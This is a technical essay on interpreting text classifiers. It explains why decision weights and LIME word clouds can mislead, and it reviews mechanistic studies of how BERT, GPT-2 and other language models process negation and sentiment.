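| Verdict y | Grim plot n | h₁ | h₂ | Score 2h₁ + 2h₂ |
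|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0 | 0.5 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 2 | −1.5 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −2 | 1.5 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

Without h₂, the score is 2h₁, which is zero for half of the reviews and cannot classify them. But h₂ averages −0.5 on positive reviews and +0.5 on negative ones, so its word cloud would be full of negative words and its large positive weight would look like a mistake.

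If h₂ were the only feature, least-squares regression would give it a weight of −0.4, which is its covariance with y (−0.5) divided by its variance (1.25). When h₁ is also included, the best weight for h₂ is +2. A feature's decision weight depends on the other features, so its sign need not match the feature's own relation to the class.

The extreme case is a suppressor variable, which *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) defines as a variable that is not associated with the target but is related to another variable that is. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure depends on age. A model can predict the disease better by adjusting for age, so age receives a weight although it doesn't predict the disease by itself. The simplest case is the earlier example, in which a second feature cancels the noise n in a feature s + n. *Minimizing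 False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses such a pair to show how weights mislead, since weights of 1 and −1 make the two features look equally important although the second contains no signal. Unlike a suppressor, the toy feature h₂ does carry information about the class, but in the opposite direction to its weight.

A suppressor's weight can also be very large. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) works out the general case with two features, x₁ = a₁y + d₁n and x₂ = d₂n. The weights that recover y are

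w₁ = 1/a₁ and w₂ = −d₁/(a₁d₂).

With a₁ = d₁ = 1 and d₂ = −0.1, the second feature (the suppressor) gets a weight of +10, ten times that of the first feature, which has all the information. Standardising the features would remove the effect of scale, but the suppressor would still have a positive weight.

Haufe and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2014, which *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) summarises. Instead of reading the weight, one computes the covariance between each feature and the model's output:

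aⱼ = Cov(hⱼ, score), or for all features together, a = Cov(h) w.

Haufe and colleagues call this the activation pattern. The weights describe how to extract the signal from the features, while the pattern describes how the signal appears in them. In the toy example, the variances are 2 and 1.25 and the covariance between the features is −1.5, so

a₁ = 2 × 2 − 1.5 × 2 = 1 and a₂ = −1.5 × 2 + 1.25 × 2 = −0.5.

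The pattern of h₂ is negative, which matches its word cloud. A pure suppressor has a pattern of zero in a model that recovers the signal exactly. Measures that shuffle or remove a feature still give a suppressor some importance, because the model uses it.

The pattern can't replace the weight, because a feature may vary with the score without contributing to it. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) points out that the pattern depends on the weights only through the model's predictions. In its experiment on images, two versions of a model had their weights fixed at zero in large, very different regions. Both still predicted well, and their patterns looked very similar, even in regions that one of them ignored. Interpreting a feature therefore requires both the weight, to see how the layer uses it, and the pattern, to see what it varies with.

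Correction would also explain why the odd feature appeared only in the dense layer. Suppose we standardise the features in the toy example and fit the model with squared error and a penalty on absolute weights. As the penalty falls from the level at which both weights are zero, h₁ gets a nonzero weight first. The corrective feature h₂ gets a positive weight only after the penalty has fallen to about 16% of that level. A sparse layer with a stronger penalty uses only h₁, the feature with the obvious meaning, and loses some accuracy. The dense layer in Wong and Santurkar's code uses 0.1% of the penalty at which all weights are zero, so many corrective features could have received nonzero weights.

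There is some evidence that sentiment models add up opposing effects. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) studied a convolutional network, an older type of model, whose 256 filters scan the text in windows of three to six words. They removed the filters one at a time on 100 SST texts and recorded how the score changed. On most texts, the changes largely cancelled out when added together. This makes correction plausible, although a filter that pushes against the final label may be responding to a different part of the sentence.

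To confirm this explanation for the SST feature, one would need to show that it has a positive weight and a negative pattern. If the explanation is right, refitting the layer without the features most correlated with it should turn its weight negative, as happens to h₂ when it is the only feature. Removing the SST feature should also reduce accuracy most where those correlated features mislead the classifier, perhaps in favourable reviews of grim films.

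### Negative words under negation

The feature might instead respond to phrases such as "not bad" and "never boring". Such phrases are mostly praise, so a positive weight would then be correct.

Dhamdhere and colleagues found filters like this in their convolutional network. They measured each filter's conductance, which is the part of the change in the output that passes through the filter as the input goes from blank to the full sentence. For a feature that feeds directly into a linear sum, this equals the weight times the change in activation. They took the filters with high conductance for "not bad" in "this is not bad" and searched about 4,000 SST sentences for others where the same filters had high conductance. Their examples include "it's never boring", "not too pretentious" and "never fails to fascinate". Most contain negated criticism, though one praises a film as "a rollicking good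 time" without any negation.

A word cloud for a positive feature that detects phrases like "not bad" could easily contain mostly negative words. For example, a feature might have an activation of 1 when a sentence contains both "not" and "bad", and 0 otherwise. LIME deletes words from the sentence to produce copies with both words, only "not", only "bad", or neither. If it gives these four cases equal weight, the activation averages 0.5 over the copies with "bad" and 0 over those without it. "Bad" therefore gets a coefficient of 0.5, although it never activates the feature alone, and "not" gets the same coefficient.

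Averaging over sentences can then drop the negation word from the cloud. Suppose "lethargic" occurs once in the validation data, in "never lethargic", with a coefficient of 0.5. "Never" occurs in 40 sentences but negates a negative word in only ten of them. If its coefficient is 0.5 in those ten and 0 in the rest, its average is 0.5 × 10/40 = 0.125. "Lethargic" would be prominent in the cloud, while "never" might not appear. So a cloud without negation words wouldn't rule out this explanation.

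Short test sentences would show the difference more clearly. The table gives the activation one would expect from four kinds of feature.

| Feature responds to | "It is bad." | "It is not bad." | "It is good." | "It is not good." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative words | High | High | Low | Low |
| Negated negative words | Low | High | Low | Low |
| Any negation | Low | High | Low | High |
| Positive meaning | Low | Fairly high | High | Low |

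If the SST feature were high only in the second column, the negation explanation would hold, at least for "bad". Repeating the test with other negative words and other cues would help show whether it holds more generally.

The evidence from Dhamdhere and colleagues shows that training can produce such features, but it applies only loosely to BERT. A convolutional filter processes neighbouring words together, so it can match "not bad" as a unit. A coordinate of BERT's CLS vector depends on information passed along by attention heads, which may or may not combine "not" with "bad".

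### A mixture of unrelated triggers

A single feature may represent more than one idea, so it may activate on some negative words and on something favourable for different reasons. Suppose it activates on 60% of positive reviews, because of common words of praise, and on 20% of negative ones, because of a few rare insults. The feature is then a useful sign of a positive review by itself, which is enough to explain its positive weight.

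The word cloud could still show mostly the insults, because it ranks words by their average coefficient, regardless of how common they are. Sharing credit between words can make this worse. Suppose a review contains two words of praise and either is enough to activate the feature. The activation then averages 1 over the copies of the review with a given one of these words and 0.5 over the copies without it, so each word gets a coefficient of 0.5. An insult that activates the feature by itself gets a coefficient of 1 and ranks above both.

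This explanation best fits the mixed sentiment that Wong and colleagues saw in the appendix clouds, and it would also account for the cleaner features of the sparse layer. When a layer may use only a few features, the fit favours those that follow the class most closely on their own, and these are likely to respond to words of one sentiment. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe a similar case, in which three filters that responded to "not good" also responded to faint praise such as "mildly amusing" and to some sentences with no clear connection.

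The mixed feature in this example is more active on positive reviews, while the corrective feature h₂ is more active on negative ones. To check whether a feature is mixed, one could also collect the texts that activate it most, group them by apparent trigger, and remove each trigger in turn to see whether the activation falls. If it falls for several unrelated triggers, the feature is a mixture. Sparse autoencoders are designed to separate such mixtures into cleaner units.

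### A misleading description by LIME

All of these explanations except the minus sign assume that the feature activates on negative words, either alone or in certain phrases. LIME's evidence for this may be wrong. Its copies include fragments such as "The is not", and BERT's activations on fragments may differ from those on intact sentences. LIME's regression adds up a separate effect for each word, although the words may act only together. The code also allows a word into a cloud after a single occurrence, so one unusual sentence can put it there.

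*On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (Wu and Ong, 2021) illustrates how much such descriptions depend on the method. Wu and Ong applied four techniques for scoring word importance, not including LIME, to BERT sentiment models. For a five-class version of SST, they listed each technique's top words among those that occurred at least five times. Two gradient-based techniques agreed on four of their top five words, including "mess" and "disturbing". A third, which passes relevance back through the layers, shared none of its top five with either of them and ranked "repetitive" and "lacks" highest.

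Wu and Ong also retrained each model from a different random start and compared the word scores. Across four datasets, the correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.91 for the two gradient techniques and from 0.73 to 0.85 for a technique that follows attention weights. With the attention technique, deleting the words it ranked highest hurt performance little more than deleting random ones. Scores for a whole model are thus fairly stable, at least with some techniques. Scores for a single coordinate could be much less stable, because coordinate 212 need not represent the same thing in different training runs.

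An easy way to check LIME's account on intact sentences is to replace "awful" with a neutral word such as "long" in many reviews and record how the feature's activation changes. If the activation doesn't fall, the word cloud is wrong and there is no response to negative words to explain. Repeating LIME with new random deletions and without rare words would show whether the cloud is at least stable.

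Even an accurate word cloud may reveal little about a feature's effect. In the convolutional network that Dhamdhere and colleagues studied, a filter's activation had a correlation of only 0.19 with the change in score when they removed the filter. Conductance, which accounts for how the rest of the network uses the filter, had a correlation of 0.88 with that change.

### Testing the clouds of the toxicity models

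Wong and colleagues also used word clouds to compare two classifiers that detect toxic online comments. Toxic-BERT has a known bias of treating mentions of identity groups as evidence of toxicity. Debiased-BERT's training was meant to reduce that bias. According to Wong and Santurkar's code, Debiased-BERT is actually a RoBERTa model, so the two classifiers differ in more than the debiasing.

With a sparse decision layer, words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the word clouds for the features that detect toxicity in Toxic-BERT. This was harder to see with the dense layer, where such words made up only 7.5% of the word clouds even across the ten most heavily weighted features. Debiasing seemed to have reversed the bias rather than removed it, since in Debiased-BERT these words no longer appeared as evidence of toxicity but made up 43% of the word clouds for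 features that detect non-toxic comments.

If this reading is right and identity words count against toxicity, adding one to a toxic comment should make the model more likely to call it harmless. Wong and colleagues tested this by appending the word "christianity" to toxic comments that Debiased-BERT had labelled correctly with its sparse layer. The label changed to non-toxic for 74.4% of them. The standard model labelled 62.2% of the same comments non-toxic when they contained the word. The standard model's figure matters more because it suggests that the refitted layer didn't create the sensitivity.

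The size of the effect is less clear. In Wong and colleagues' three printed examples, the toxicity score fell from 0.52 to 0.49, from 0.52 to 0.48 and from 0.51 to 0.45. All three comments started just above the threshold of 0.5, so a small shift was enough to change the label. A sparse layer may produce many scores near 0.5, because the penalty that shrinks its weights also pulls its probabilities towards the middle. Wong and colleagues report no comparison with a neutral word such as "yesterday", which might also lower the score by diluting a short insult. The test links the word to the label but doesn't show that the features in the word clouds are responsible for the effect.

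Even so, inserting a word can show whether the model overcorrects for it, which weights and word clouds can't. A feature that responds to "christianity" and counts against toxicity could be a correction, like h₂ in the toy example, for other features that still treat the word as a sign of toxicity. If the correction were exact, adding the word would leave the score unchanged. The score fell, so the model overcorrects, unless a neutral word would have had the same effect.

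The same test would work for the sentiment model. One could add a negative word such as "dull" to reviews, without negating it, and record the feature's activation and the final score. If the activation rises but the score falls, the rest of the model outweighs the feature, and its positive weight does no visible harm in those reviews. If the score rises, the model is wrongly counting the negative word as evidence of a positive review.

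## How does a model combine "not" with the word it negates?

A feature that responds to "not bad" but not to "bad" depends on both words together. The decision layer can't create such a feature because it only adds its inputs.

### Why adding up words cannot work

Let g, d and n be the weights of "good", "bad" and "not", and let b be the constant. The classifier must meet four conditions to label four short phrases correctly.

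| Phrase | Correct label | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | Positive | g + b > 0 |
| "bad" | Negative | d + b < 0 |
| "not good" | Negative | g + n + b < 0 |
| "not bad" | Positive | d + n + b > 0 |

Adding the conditions for "good" and "not bad" gives g + d + n + 2b > 0. Adding the conditions for "bad" and "not good" gives g + d + n + 2b < 0. Both can't be true, so no choice of weights labels more than three of the four phrases correctly. With g = 1, d = −1, n = −1.5 and b = 0, the classifier labels "good", "bad" and "not good" correctly but gives "not bad" a score of −2.5, lower than the −1 it gives "bad".

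BERT also has a separate vector for each position, but the extra one in "not bad" doesn't help, because the same argument works for phrases of equal length. If "so good" and "so bad" replace the single words, the weight of "so" appears once in each of the two sums and the contradiction remains.

If each of the 768 features is a sum of separate word effects, multiplying the features by their decision weights and adding the results gives another sum with one fixed weight per word, so the effect of "not" still can't depend on the other words. At least one coordinate of the CLS vector must therefore already depend on the combination of "not" and the word it negates.

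A single non-linear step is enough to produce such a feature. Let x_not, x_good and x_bad be 1 if the word is present and 0 if it isn't, and define two units:

u = max(0, x_not + x_bad − 1) and v = max(0, x_not + x_good − 1).

The unit u is 1 only for "not bad", and v is 1 only for "not good". The score x_good − x_bad + 2u − 2v is then +1 for "good" and "not bad" and −1 for "bad" and "not good", as required. The unit u responds to negated criticism and has a positive weight. Features like it could explain the puzzling word cloud in the SST model.

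BERT needs two steps to build something like u. An attention head first has to bring information about the two words together, at "bad" or at CLS. An MLP can then combine that information using its non-linear units. Attention may do part of the combining, since the weight a head gives a word depends on the query and the key together.

The convolutional network that Dhamdhere and colleagues studied doesn't need the transport step, because each of its filters processes neighbouring words together. However, a filter can't combine a cue with a word outside its window.

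### Negation is not a plain reversal

The toy score turns −1 for "bad" into +1 for "not bad". Negation is less regular in ordinary English, as Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) showed in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* by measuring how people judge such phrases. They collected 1,621 positive and negative words and 1,586 phrases that combine these words with negators ("no", "never"), modals ("might") or degree adverbs ("fairly"). Crowd workers saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. A term's score is the percentage of times people chose it as most positive minus the percentage of times they chose it as most negative, on a scale from −1 to 1.

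Ten people judged each group of four. Kiritchenko and Mohammad split the responses into two halves, computed scores from each half, and found a correlation of 0.98 between the two sets of scores. They also estimated that English speakers begin to notice a difference in sentiment at about 0.07 points.

On average, a negator lowered the score of a positive word by 0.926 points and raised the score of a negative word by 0.791. Of 265 phrases with a positive word, 264 scored noticeably lower than the word alone, and all 71 phrases with a negative word scored noticeably higher. These results are stronger evidence against fixed weights than the four phrases alone. Even if "not bad" were only neutral, adding "not" would have to lower some words' scores and raise others', which a single weight n can't do.

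Programmers of earlier sentiment systems usually handled negation with one of two rules. The reversal hypothesis changes the sign of the word's score:

score(not w) = −score(w).

The shift hypothesis moves the score towards the opposite side by a fixed amount c:

score(not w) = score(w) − sign(score(w)) × c.

The rules can give very different predictions. "Severe" has a score of −0.833. Reversal predicts +0.833 for "not severe", which would make it strong praise. A shift of 0.791, the measured average for negative words, predicts −0.042, which is nearly neutral. "Favor" has a score of 0.653. When it is negated, reversal predicts −0.653 and a shift of 0.926 predicts −0.273.

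Kiritchenko and Mohammad conclude that neither reversing a word's score nor shifting it by a fixed amount captures the effect of negation accurately. On average, "will not be" changes a word's score by 0.41 points more than "never" does, and the same negator affects different words differently. Reversal predicts the same score for a word whichever negator comes before it. A single fixed shift does too, and it also predicts that positive and negative words move equally far, when in fact positive words move further. Kiritchenko and Mohammad therefore expect systems that learn the effect from data to do better than hand-written rules.

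The scores describe short phrases without context, so they may not hold for whole reviews, where tone and emphasis matter. They do suggest that a good classifier has to learn an effect that depends on both the negation cue and the word it negates. A model with a single internal mechanism that reverses sentiment would get many two-class labels right but still misjudge phrases near the boundary between positive and negative, such as "not severe".

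### Word interactions in a fine-tuned classifier

One can measure from the outside whether a classifier combines two words. Take the score with both words present, subtract the scores with only one of them, and add the score with neither:

interaction = score(not, bad) − score(bad) − score(not) + score(neither).

The result is zero for any sum of fixed word weights, and 1 − (−1) − 0 + 0 = 2 for the toy score with the units u and v.

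Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) developed a related measure, Integrated Hessians, in *Explaining Explanations*. It adds up how much a change in one word's vector alters the effect of another word's vector on the model's score as the input goes gradually from blank to the full sentence. They applied it to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, after fine-tuning on SST. In "this movie was not bad", the words "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction, although "bad" on its own counted against the positive label.

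This is direct evidence that a fine-tuned transformer can do more with "not bad" than add up the separate effects of the two words. Such an example doesn't show which layer combines the words or which features represent the result. Most of the evidence on those points comes from generative models, which predict the next word of a text instead of choosing between classes.

### Sentiment that flips inside GPT-2

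Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a direction in the activations of GPT-2 small that separates positive from negative words. They recorded the model's activation vector at the adjective, such as "incredible" or "horrible", in short artificial film reviews. Five methods of fitting the direction gave similar results.

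They then made 27 examples with a negated word, such as "doubt" in "Don't doubt it", and compared the activation along this direction in the first and tenth layers. Depending on the method, the sign flipped in 78% to 100% of the examples. The activation for words such as "fail" and "uncertain" started negative and became positive after a few layers. The size of the change was less consistent, with medians between 44% and 107%.

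Tigges and colleagues read these values from the model's activations, but didn't change the flipped value to test whether the output on a negated sentence would change too. They did show that the direction matters for sentiment in general. In Pythia-1.4b, another generative model, they took pairs of SST phrases with opposite sentiment and swapped only the part of a single layer's activation that lies along the direction. This reversed the model's answer for 53.5% of the pairs. The model therefore probably uses the flipped activations, but 27 examples are few, and the effect on the output for negated sentences is inferred.

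GPT-2 reads from left to right, so the vector at "not" can't contain information about a later "bad". The model has to combine the two at "bad" or after it. Tigges and colleagues suspect that MLPs do much of the combining, which would fit the need for a non-linear step, but they leave the question open.

They also found that a model can store sentiment at tokens that don't express it, such as commas. They tested a larger Pythia model on SST reviews that contained at least one comma and that the model had classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half as much. The model evidently collects the sentiment of the preceding words at commas, which Tigges and colleagues compare to BERT's CLS token. If a classifier works in the same way, a negated "bad" may already have a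 positive value by the time its information reaches the CLS vector.

### Attention shortcuts that override negation

A model can register "not" correctly and still give the wrong answer. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six generative models with about 7 billion parameters each and no instruction tuning. They wrote 162 questions in four wordings each, for a total of 648 pairs of prompts. In one pair, the affirmative prompt is "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a", and the negated prompt replaces "indeed" with "not". A model is correct if it scores "frog" above "dog" on the affirmative prompt and "dog" above "frog" on the negated one.

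They also measured sensitivity, the percentage of pairs in which negation moves the scores in the right direction, even if not far enough to change the answer. The table's last column gives accuracy after they switched off attention in the later layers.

| Percent | Affirmative prompts | Negated prompts | Sensitivity | Negated, late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
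| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

The models respond to "not" in over 95% of pairs, but they still favor the affirmative answer on about half the negated prompts. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to attention heads in the later layers, which pass on simple associations, such as "amphibian" with "frog", regardless of the "not".

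To test this, they chose a layer and restricted every head from that layer on to the current token and the start-of-text token, which has no meaningful content, so the heads could no longer bring in information from other words. Accuracy on the negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 points. When the restriction began at the layer that worked best for negation, accuracy on affirmative prompts was nearly normal, so the later heads added little useful information for these questions.

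Zhou and colleagues seem to overstate the result when they say that this largely recovers the expected behaviour. The models still get about a third of the negated prompts wrong, when guessing between the two possible answers would get half wrong. The accuracy figures are also probably somewhat too high, because they come from the best layer for each model, chosen on the same prompts. The shortcut heads explain only part of the failure.

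The attention heads seem to develop early. In training snapshots, OLMo-2 was sensitive to negation from an early stage, although its accuracy on negated prompts first dropped sharply, then rose and levelled off. Attention heads can also form shortcuts based on other cues, such as actors' names in film reviews.

### Building "not bad" or weakening "bad"

Zhou and colleagues also traced how two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, process negation when they handle it correctly. To test the transport step first, they took the vector at the last token of the negated phrase in each prompt, reduced it to two dimensions and fitted a linear classifier to predict whether the phrase was negated. The classifier's accuracy was close to perfect by layer 4, so information about "not" reaches the negated word very early.

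Attention heads in the middle layers then carry information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. In Llama, switching off attention around layer 14 sharply lowered accuracy on negated prompts. Switching it off around layer 17 raised accuracy, because the shortcut heads are there.

The information these middle heads carry could take two forms. Under suppression, the model first promotes everything that fits the noun, such as all animals, and then demotes those with the negated property. Under construction, it builds a new representation of the whole phrase, so "not gas" becomes something like "solid".

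To tell these apart, Zhou and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens. They took the attention output of nine middle layers and applied the matrix that normally turns the model's last vector into word scores. The output promoted "solid" for "not gas" and "America" for "not in Asia". They then used another language model to check the ten most promoted words in each layer. For over 80% of the examples, at least one was related to the negated phrase. To test for suppression, they checked the most demoted words the same way, and for over 30% of the examples, at least one was related to the original concept.

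Each example has 90 chances of a match, ten words in each of nine layers, so some matches may be accidental. The checking model's instructions also allowed loose connections, such as "remaining" for "not biodegradable". But both counts peak at layer 14, where switching off attention does the most harm, and chance wouldn't produce that. Both mechanisms seem to exist. The argument that construction is the stronger one is reasonable, but it is based on word counts.

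If BERT constructs a meaning for "not bad", some features will become more active on that phrase, and the decision layer can give them positive weights. If BERT only suppresses "bad", a feature for negative words will be less active, and no feature needs to respond to the phrase itself. Suppression alone would leave "not bad" near neutral, where the average shift measured by Kiritchenko and Mohammad would put "not severe".

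### Which heads in GPT-2 respond to "not"?

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, tried to identify the individual heads in GPT-2 small. They wrote 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences from eight templates and measured how negation changes the probability of a target word t:

NES = log P(t | affirmative) − log P(t | negated).

The researchers took the activations from the affirmative sentence, inserted them into the model's run on the negated sentence, and recorded how much the Negation Effect Score (NES) changed. Layers 4 to 6 had the largest effect, and head 11 in layer 5 and head 4 in layer 4 stood out. Removing randomly chosen heads had little effect.

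The score is hard to interpret, however. Al Mofael and colleagues count a positive score as a failure because it means the target is more likely after the affirmative text than after the negated one. But if the target is "France", a model that handles "not" correctly should make it less likely after "Paris is not the capital of" than after "Paris is the capital of", which gives a positive score. On their capital-city template, every pair counted as a failure, with an average score of 2.04. If the targets were correct answers like "France", negation typically made them about eight times less likely, which looks more like success than failure.

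For the same reason, it isn't clear what their ablations show. Removing the top heads raised the score on their own sentences, which they interpreted as weaker sensitivity to negation. On xNot360, a public set of 360 pairs, removing eight heads lowered the score from 0.762 to 0.755. Such a small change in the opposite direction is weak support for a general negation circuit. The evidence does support a rougher conclusion, that in both GPT-2 (12 layers) and Llama (32 layers), attention somewhat before or around the middle of the network affects how strongly "not" changes the prediction.

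### Combining negation with a second sentence

In inference tasks, a model has to combine negation with more than one word. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) prompted two generative models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini Instruct, without changing their parameters. They gave the models short assumptions and a claim, and asked whether the claim was true, false or unknown. Given the assumption "John did not visit PlaceA", the claim "John visited PlaceA" is false, and "John visited PlaceB" is unknown.

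They propose that a model computes two things. It checks whether the assumption and the claim describe the same event (m = 1) or not (m = 0), and it checks whether their polarities agree. An affirmative sentence has polarity p = +1 and a negated one p = −1, so the relative polarity is the product

ρ = p(assumption) × p(claim).

The answer is "true" when m × ρ is +1, "false" when it is −1 and "unknown" when it is 0. If the events in the two sentences match, the answer is "true" when both sentences are affirmative or both are negated, and "false" when only one is negated. This is the same pattern as in the four phrases with "good" and "bad", so adding fixed weights for the two polarities can't produce it.

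The models' answers fit the proposal well. Given three assumptions, only one of which matched the claim, Qwen3-8B answered correctly 98.9% of the time and Phi-4 Mini 89.4%. In Qwen3-8B, adding or removing a negation in the matching assumption changed the difference between the scores for "true" and "false" 37 times as much as doing so in an irrelevant assumption. In Phi-4 Mini, the change was 15 times as large. The models evidently tie a negation to its own sentence rather than just counting negation words.

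For each of these quantities, Doan and colleagues then trained a search procedure to find a 64-dimensional part of the model's vector that carries it. They copied this part from one prompt into another and checked whether the answer changed as it should if the proposal is right. The table gives success rates in percent, each for the control condition with the worst result. "Claim" means the last token of the claim, and "answer" means the token right before the model answers.

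| Quantity | Phi-4 Mini: claim | Phi-4 Mini: answer | Qwen3-8B: claim | Qwen3-8B: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity of the assumption | 68.3 | 41.7 | 70.2 | 15.3 |
| Polarity of the claim | 77.0 | 52.4 | 88.1 | 13.3 |
| Relative polarity | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| Matching event | 88.4 | 68.9 | 90.7 | 62.9 |

Both individual polarities are much harder to find just before the answer than at the end of the claim, while the relative polarity stays intact, as one would expect if the models combine the negations first and then use the result. But when the events match, the relative polarity always agrees with the answer, so the procedure may have found the model's decision between "true" and "false" rather than a separate comparison of polarities. When Doan and colleagues copied the relative polarity from a prompt with a different matching state, it preserved the label in at most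 13.5% of the cases where it should have.

It did transfer to other ways of expressing negation. The researchers trained the search on sentences with "did not", and the same part of the vector worked in over 96% of cases with "didn't", "never" and "failed to". Since "failed to" contains no negation word, this part doesn't just record the presence of a familiar cue. On 620 examples from MNLI, copying it moved the preference between "true" and "false" as predicted in 84% to 95% of cases, although Phi-4 Mini answered only 54.8% of these examples correctly before the copying.

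### Three kinds of negation feature

Models can also represent negation internally with single features. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, studied six instruction-tuned generative models translating between languages. They wrote pairs of sentences that differ only in negation, such as "He is happy with the price" and "He is not happy with the price". They then averaged the difference between the two activations at the negated word to get a direction for negation.

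Adding this direction to the activations of an affirmative English sentence made the models insert a negation into the translation in 87% to 99% of cases. Subtracting it from the activations of a negated sentence removed the negation in 77% to 95% of cases. Random directions of the same length never added a negation and removed one in at most 8% of cases, taking the median over five tries.

In three of the models, Nguyen and colleagues also found a single SAE unit with nearly the same power. They ranked the units by how much more active they were on negated sentences, tested the top ten in each promising layer, and kept the one that controlled negation best in English. The table shows where each chosen unit fires in 150 negated English sentences and how often it added or removed a negation in separate English test sentences.

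| Model | Nguyen and colleagues' description | Frequent tokens in negated sentences | Added / removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Negation markers | "not" (132), "the" (23), "cannot" (18) | 96.0 / 91.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Words in a negated context | Full stop (83), "the" (19), "read" (5) | 83.8 / 91.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Both | "not" (132), full stop (107), "the" (37) | 97.0 / 95.0 |

On the 150 affirmative sentences, the listed tokens almost never activated these units. The three descriptions are useful but not sharply distinct. In English, Llama's unit fires mostly on the full stop, which resembles Tigges and colleagues' finding that sentiment information collects at punctuation. In French, it fires most often on "pas", a negation marker.

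The evidence for each kind of feature also comes from one unit in one model, and Nguyen and colleagues picked those units because they control translation well. Other units in the same models may respond to negation differently. In another test, a linear classifier detected negation perfectly across a wider range of layers than the range where adding the direction changed the translation. A feature that merely indicates negation may therefore have little effect on how the model handles negation.

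None of the three kinds alone would explain the odd feature in the SST model. A marker detector and a feature that fires on any word in a negated context both respond to "not good" and "not bad" alike, so neither gives the decision layer a basis for choosing a label. To do that, a feature would have to respond specifically to negated criticism or to the resulting positive meaning.

### What it would take to test this in BERT

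Of these results, only those for the convolutional network studied by Dhamdhere and colleagues and the DistilBERT example concern trained sentiment classifiers. GPT-2, the Pythia models, the six models that Zhou and colleagues tested, the prompted inference models and the translation models are generative, and none of them classifies text by applying a decision layer to a CLS vector.

Doan and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Geiger, Richardson and Potts swapped parts of the activations of a BERT model fine-tuned on an inference dataset about negation and word meaning. They concluded that such models partly implement an algorithm that links negation and word meaning. There is no comparable test for the SST model.

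The results from generative models may not carry over to BERT. BERT reads in both directions, so it can combine "not" and "bad" at the position of either word or at the CLS token. It is also much smaller than most of the generative models, and its task is simpler. A generative model has to find a plausible word after "not a gas", whereas a sentiment classifier needs only one score and could learn "not bad" as a fixed expression.

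The decision layer makes one part of the test easy. Let hᵢ be the activation of coordinate i on sentences such as "It is so good", and compute for each coordinate

Iᵢ = hᵢ(not bad) − hᵢ(so bad) − hᵢ(not good) + hᵢ(so good).

Because the decision layer computes a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, the same combination of the four scores equals Σ wᵢIᵢ exactly, and the constant cancels. So wᵢIᵢ is the part of the negation effect that passes through coordinate i. Iᵢ is 0 for a feature that responds equally to any negation, and for one that responds equally to negative words with or without "not" before them. If the odd SST feature had a large positive product, it would be helping the model process negation.

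To find out where BERT combines the words, one could block attention between "not" and "bad" in a few layers at a time and see whether the score for "It is not bad" falls to that of "It is so bad". If it does, the model combines them at one of the two words. If the score falls only when one blocks the CLS token's attention to "not", the model combines them at CLS. One could check the first result by copying the vector at "bad" from "It is not bad" into "It is so bad", which should raise the score.

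Both tests should include rare combinations such as "not turgid" as well as common ones such as "not bad". A model that has memorised common phrases would fail only on the rare ones.

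## When is a negation or sentiment word a shortcut rather than evidence?

A classifier needs the word "not" to classify "not turgid" correctly, yet researchers often list negation words among the shortcuts that classifiers learn. Calling a word a shortcut involves three claims that each need separate evidence: the word correlates with a label in the data, the model uses the word, and this use is wrong.

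### Correlation, use and misuse

A word correlates with a label if the label is more or less common among texts with the word than among texts in general. This correlation is measured without a model, so it can't show how a model uses the word. For example, Ravuru and Srivastava found a word pattern that is strongly associated with contradiction in MNLI, but neither BERT nor RoBERTa measurably relied on it.

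A model can also use a word that doesn't correlate with any label. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, built an artificial task with sequences of ten symbols. The label is 1 if either the first two symbols are identical or the symbol 2 occurs somewhere, but not both. In one version of the data, symbol 2 was equally common with both labels, yet no model could solve the task without checking for it. Similarly, if "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad" are equally common, "not" doesn't predict the label by itself, although every label depends on whether it is present.

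A classifier can rely on "not" without misusing it. One that scores "It is not bad" higher than "It is bad" uses the word correctly. One that lowers the score whenever "not" appears misuses it, and would treat "not only funny but moving" as negative. Testing them on "not good" wouldn't reveal the difference, because both classifiers get it right.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, tested whether a model learns the correlations between words and labels in its data. They fine-tuned ALBERT, a compact variant of BERT, on SNLI, an inference dataset similar to MNLI. For each label, they gave the model the 50 words most strongly correlated with it and the 50 most weakly correlated, each word alone. The strongly correlated words raised the label's probability more than the weakly correlated ones did, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for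 neutral. For RoBERTa, fine-tuned on a much smaller inference dataset, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points.

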